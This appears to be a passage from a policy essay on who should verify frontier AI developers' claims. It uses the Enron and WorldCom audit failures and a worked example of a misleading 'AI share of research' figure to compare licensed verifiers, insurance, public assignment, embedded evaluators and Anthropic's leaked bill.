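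The audit committees of Enron and WorldCom apparently never saw Andersen's bluntest assessments of the risk. This is less likely to recur in the same form with METR, because a developer's directors can read METR's published reviews. But directors also need the details that the public versions leave out, which may be the most alarming. Brundage and colleagues want the full report to go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. A contract could require this now with almost no downside, since the directors may already see the company's secrets.

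### An invented example: 26 percent or 6.6 percent?

Andersen at least had rules to apply. GAAP did not allow WorldCom to record its line costs as assets, and any auditor who found the entries could have said that they broke the rules. According to Brundage and colleagues, nobody has yet produced generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. A verifier could therefore carefully check a figure such as AI's share of research and still approve a misleading number.

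Suppose a developer finished 100 research projects last year. AI led 26 of them, which took two person-days of staff time each. People led the other 74, which took ten person-days each. The AI-led projects make up 26 percent of the total by count but only 6.6 percent by staff time (52 of 792 person-days).

If the developer asks a verifier to confirm that AI led 26 percent of its projects, the verifier will check the project list, test the labels and approve the figure. If it asks another verifier to confirm that AI-led projects took up 6.6 percent of staff time, that verifier will check the time sheets and approve that figure too. Both approvals are correct, so a developer can commission the first check to impress investors or the second to calm regulators. The 26 percent figure becomes misleading when the developer shortens it to "AI does 26 percent of our research" and lets readers assume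 that this means a quarter of the work.

The effort figure can mislead too. Suppose each AI-led project would have taken people ten days without AI. AI then took on work worth 260 days out of 1,000, and its share is 26 percent again. The two days of staff time could mean that the projects were easy, or that AI did hard projects quickly. The count has a different weakness, because the developer can raise it by splitting projects into smaller ones:

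| What the developer counts | AI-led | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 26 | 100 | 26 percent |
| Projects, after splitting each AI-led project in two | 52 | 126 | 41 percent |
| Days that staff spent | 52 | 792 | 6.6 percent |
| Days the work would have taken without AI, at ten per project | 260 | 1,000 | 26 percent |

Before anyone starts counting, the developer would have to define what qualifies as one project, what "led" means, and whether the share refers to projects, time spent or time the work would otherwise have taken. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions and measures before safety tests, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results. If the developer later changed a definition, it would have to recalculate the earlier figures. Publishing the count and the effort side by side would prevent much of the confusion.

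Even with good definitions, the measured share can be wrong if the list of projects is incomplete. Suppose engineers also completed 20 projects of ten days each that were left off the list. AI's true share by count would be 26 of 120, or 22 percent. A sample drawn from the list would not reveal the missing projects, because every project on it is real and correctly labeled. Andersen made this mistake when it tested WorldCom's capital spending using a list that left out the false entries.

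A verifier can remedy this by comparing the list with a record that someone keeps for another purpose. In this example, payroll records would show 992 days of research against 792 on the list, and the developer would have to explain the missing 200.

The verifier also needs to choose its own sample. If people had rewritten six of the 26 "AI-led" projects, a verifier that picked ten at random would have about a 97 percent chance of including at least one of the six. If the developer picked the ten, the chance could be zero. To recognize a rewritten project, the verifier would need to see the drafts and edit history and talk to the engineers involved. It would also need the right to publish the figure it thinks fairest, along with any of its requests that the developer refused.

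### Who picks and pays the verifier?

By late 2026, researchers, legislators and Anthropic itself had put forward several ways to organize outside checks. They mainly concern safety and catastrophic risk, so a figure for AI's share of research would fall under most of them only where it bears on those risks. Their terms differ as follows:

| Proposal | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | Stated safeguard |
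|---|---|---|---|
| Audits at four levels of assurance | The developer at first; independent selection at the highest level | The developer at first; someone else at the third level | Independence rules that tighten with each level |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer | A government license |
| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums | The insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk |
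| Public assignment or pooled funding | A public body | Taxpayers or a levy on developers | The verifier does not need the developer's business |
| Evaluators inside the developer | The developer, under Anthropic's present arrangement | Varies; METR takes no fee | Continuous access like an employee's |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The developer | The developer may pay | Pay that does not depend on the result, and a duty to report imminent risks |

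### Assurance levels and the shortage of experts

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. It would take a few weeks or months and rely heavily on the company's own statements. A second-level audit would take at least several months and cost about $1 million or more. Auditors would interview staff in several departments and repeat a sample of the company's own tests. Checking a figure for AI-led research would require roughly this kind of work. The two highest levels involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

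The best argument for grading audits this way is that readers learn how much the auditor examined. Andersen's opinion on WorldCom did not disclose that Andersen had never seen the ledger. If Andersen had been required to label the audit as relying heavily on trust, investors might have given it less weight.

The independence rules fit the levels less well. The second level adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and requires auditors to spread their revenue over more clients. The third level is the first to require that someone other than the developer pay, and Brundage and colleagues do not think that level is feasible yet. But the obstacles to such deep audits are largely technical, and a third party could pay for a simple audit without overcoming them. Brundage and colleagues do acknowledge that even an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the result may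 fear losing future work, and they called for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

Stricter rules on financial conflicts could exclude the few people able to do the work. Many experts on frontier AI own shares in a developer, and former employees of a private company may find it hard to sell theirs quickly. A verifier without conflicts would not be much use if it didn't know where to look, and knowledge is already scarce. METR's Beth Barnes wrote that experts are "not on top of it", according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*.

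Brundage and colleagues answer that only lead auditors need to follow the strictest rule, which is not to own shares in the developer they audit. A recent employee could still work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but would have to disclose any shares. The lead auditor could then become a front for an insider who does the real work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it could happen under any rules. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

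Andersen's history gives this answer some support. The PSG's members understood Enron's accounting at least as well as the Houston partners did, and they did not have to keep Enron happy. So expertise does not have to come from people who depend on the client. But a young field may need years to train enough such people, and until then disclosure is probably a better compromise than a ban.

### Licensed verifiers or insurers

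The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the state decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organizations to certify that developers meet them. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that any rules they write will soon be out of date. Supporters also argue that licensed verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to improve their methods.

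Several legislatures have considered using verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a developer in court but not fully protect it from liability. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from liability, but it failed. Massachusetts has considered making developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

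The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under such schemes, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. A lenient verifier could also lose its license, but that risk would be an effective deterrent only if the licensing body reviews verifiers' work and acts quickly. Andersen's accountants had licenses too, and the Texas board did not announce its case against Bauer and Bass until almost four years after Enron's bankruptcy.

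The institute would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would have its own capital at stake more directly than Andersen did or a licensed verifier would. If it misjudged a developer, it would have to pay for the harm, so it would have a reason to inspect carefully and charge careless companies more.

Relying on insurers works best for harms they can afford to cover. Suppose an insurer would go bankrupt after paying out $2 billion, and a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $20 million, and it would base its premiums and inspections on the smaller number. Insurers also have no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate the odds, and some have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks.

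In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that liability cannot ensure safety without regulation, and agrees because the incentives don't line up. A supporter of insurance could answer that $20 million is still a good reason to send inspectors, and a better one than a verifier has if it loses nothing in a disaster. Both points seem right, so insurance looks more useful as an addition to other checks than as a replacement.

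Ordinary liability insurance would also do little to keep reported figures accurate. A developer that overstates how much of its research AI performs may mislead investors without causing an accident. The insurer would have no reason to check the figure unless the policy also covered shareholder lawsuits.

### Public assignment and pooled money

Verifiers would have less reason to please developers if a public body assigned them and paid them from a common fund. Factory auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully under such a system, which also included repeat checks. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry.

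Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that auditing five developers at the second level would cost at least $5 million. California's strictest rules begin to apply at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would be 0.2 percent of that.

Staffing and concentrated power are harder problems. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough specialists, or keep up with changes in the models. They also dislike giving one institution so much control over AI oversight. An administration hostile to a developer could use an unfavorable audit against it.

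But a public body can assign and pay private verifiers without doing the audits itself, which at least partly answers the objection about staff. It would still need enough verifiers to choose from. Anthropic named three in October and was in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face. If only two or three organizations can do a given kind of work, assigning them at random will not change much, although paying them from a separate source still could.

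### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and would report incidents. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included the proposal as one of five principles for legislation.

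The case for placing verifiers inside AI developers rests on the weakness of written reports. Anthropic's reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but as Ball (2026) pointed out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, the September essay conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A verifier inside the building can open a file that nobody thought to mention. WorldCom supports this argument, because Cynthia Cooper's team found the fraud in under three weeks by searching the company's systems and walking into people's offices.

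Enron shows the risk of relying too much on having verifiers work on site. Many of Andersen's auditors worked only at Enron's headquarters, and they understood most of the deals that distorted its accounts. Working there did not make them strict, and it may have made them more sympathetic to the people they saw every day. An evaluator who works in an AI developer's offices could likewise come to see its shortcuts as normal.

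Banks cannot dismiss their examiners, and a law could likewise stop AI developers from dismissing their evaluators. Moving evaluators between developers every year or two would also make them less likely to become too comfortable with any one developer.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require developers to have independent evaluators check their models, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the amount did not depend on the result.

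Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that under the draft bill evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. But the bill would make outside evaluation a legal duty without waiting for an agency to build a licensing system, and small new evaluators could start work at once. An administration also could not punish a developer by withdrawing its evaluator's license. Hashim is mostly critical of the bill but credits it with useful provisions on the risks of automated AI research, where developers' own figures are hardest to check.

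Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Andersen charged WorldCom less than the audit cost to perform, which suggests that this could happen even in a licensed profession. The rule about pay adds little protection, because what Andersen stood to lose by qualifying its opinion on Enron was the next year's business.

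A lenient evaluator would do extra damage under this bill. Commerce could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, and the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be the evaluator the developer had picked, as Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would rewrite the parts of the bill that override state laws, and that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. This position is closer to Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for governments and industry to set such standards and make sure evaluators had funding and access. In November Amodei added that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.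 If a new draft follows these statements, a state could require evaluators to have licenses or bar them from taking a developer's money. If no state did so, a developer could still hire whichever evaluator it found least demanding.
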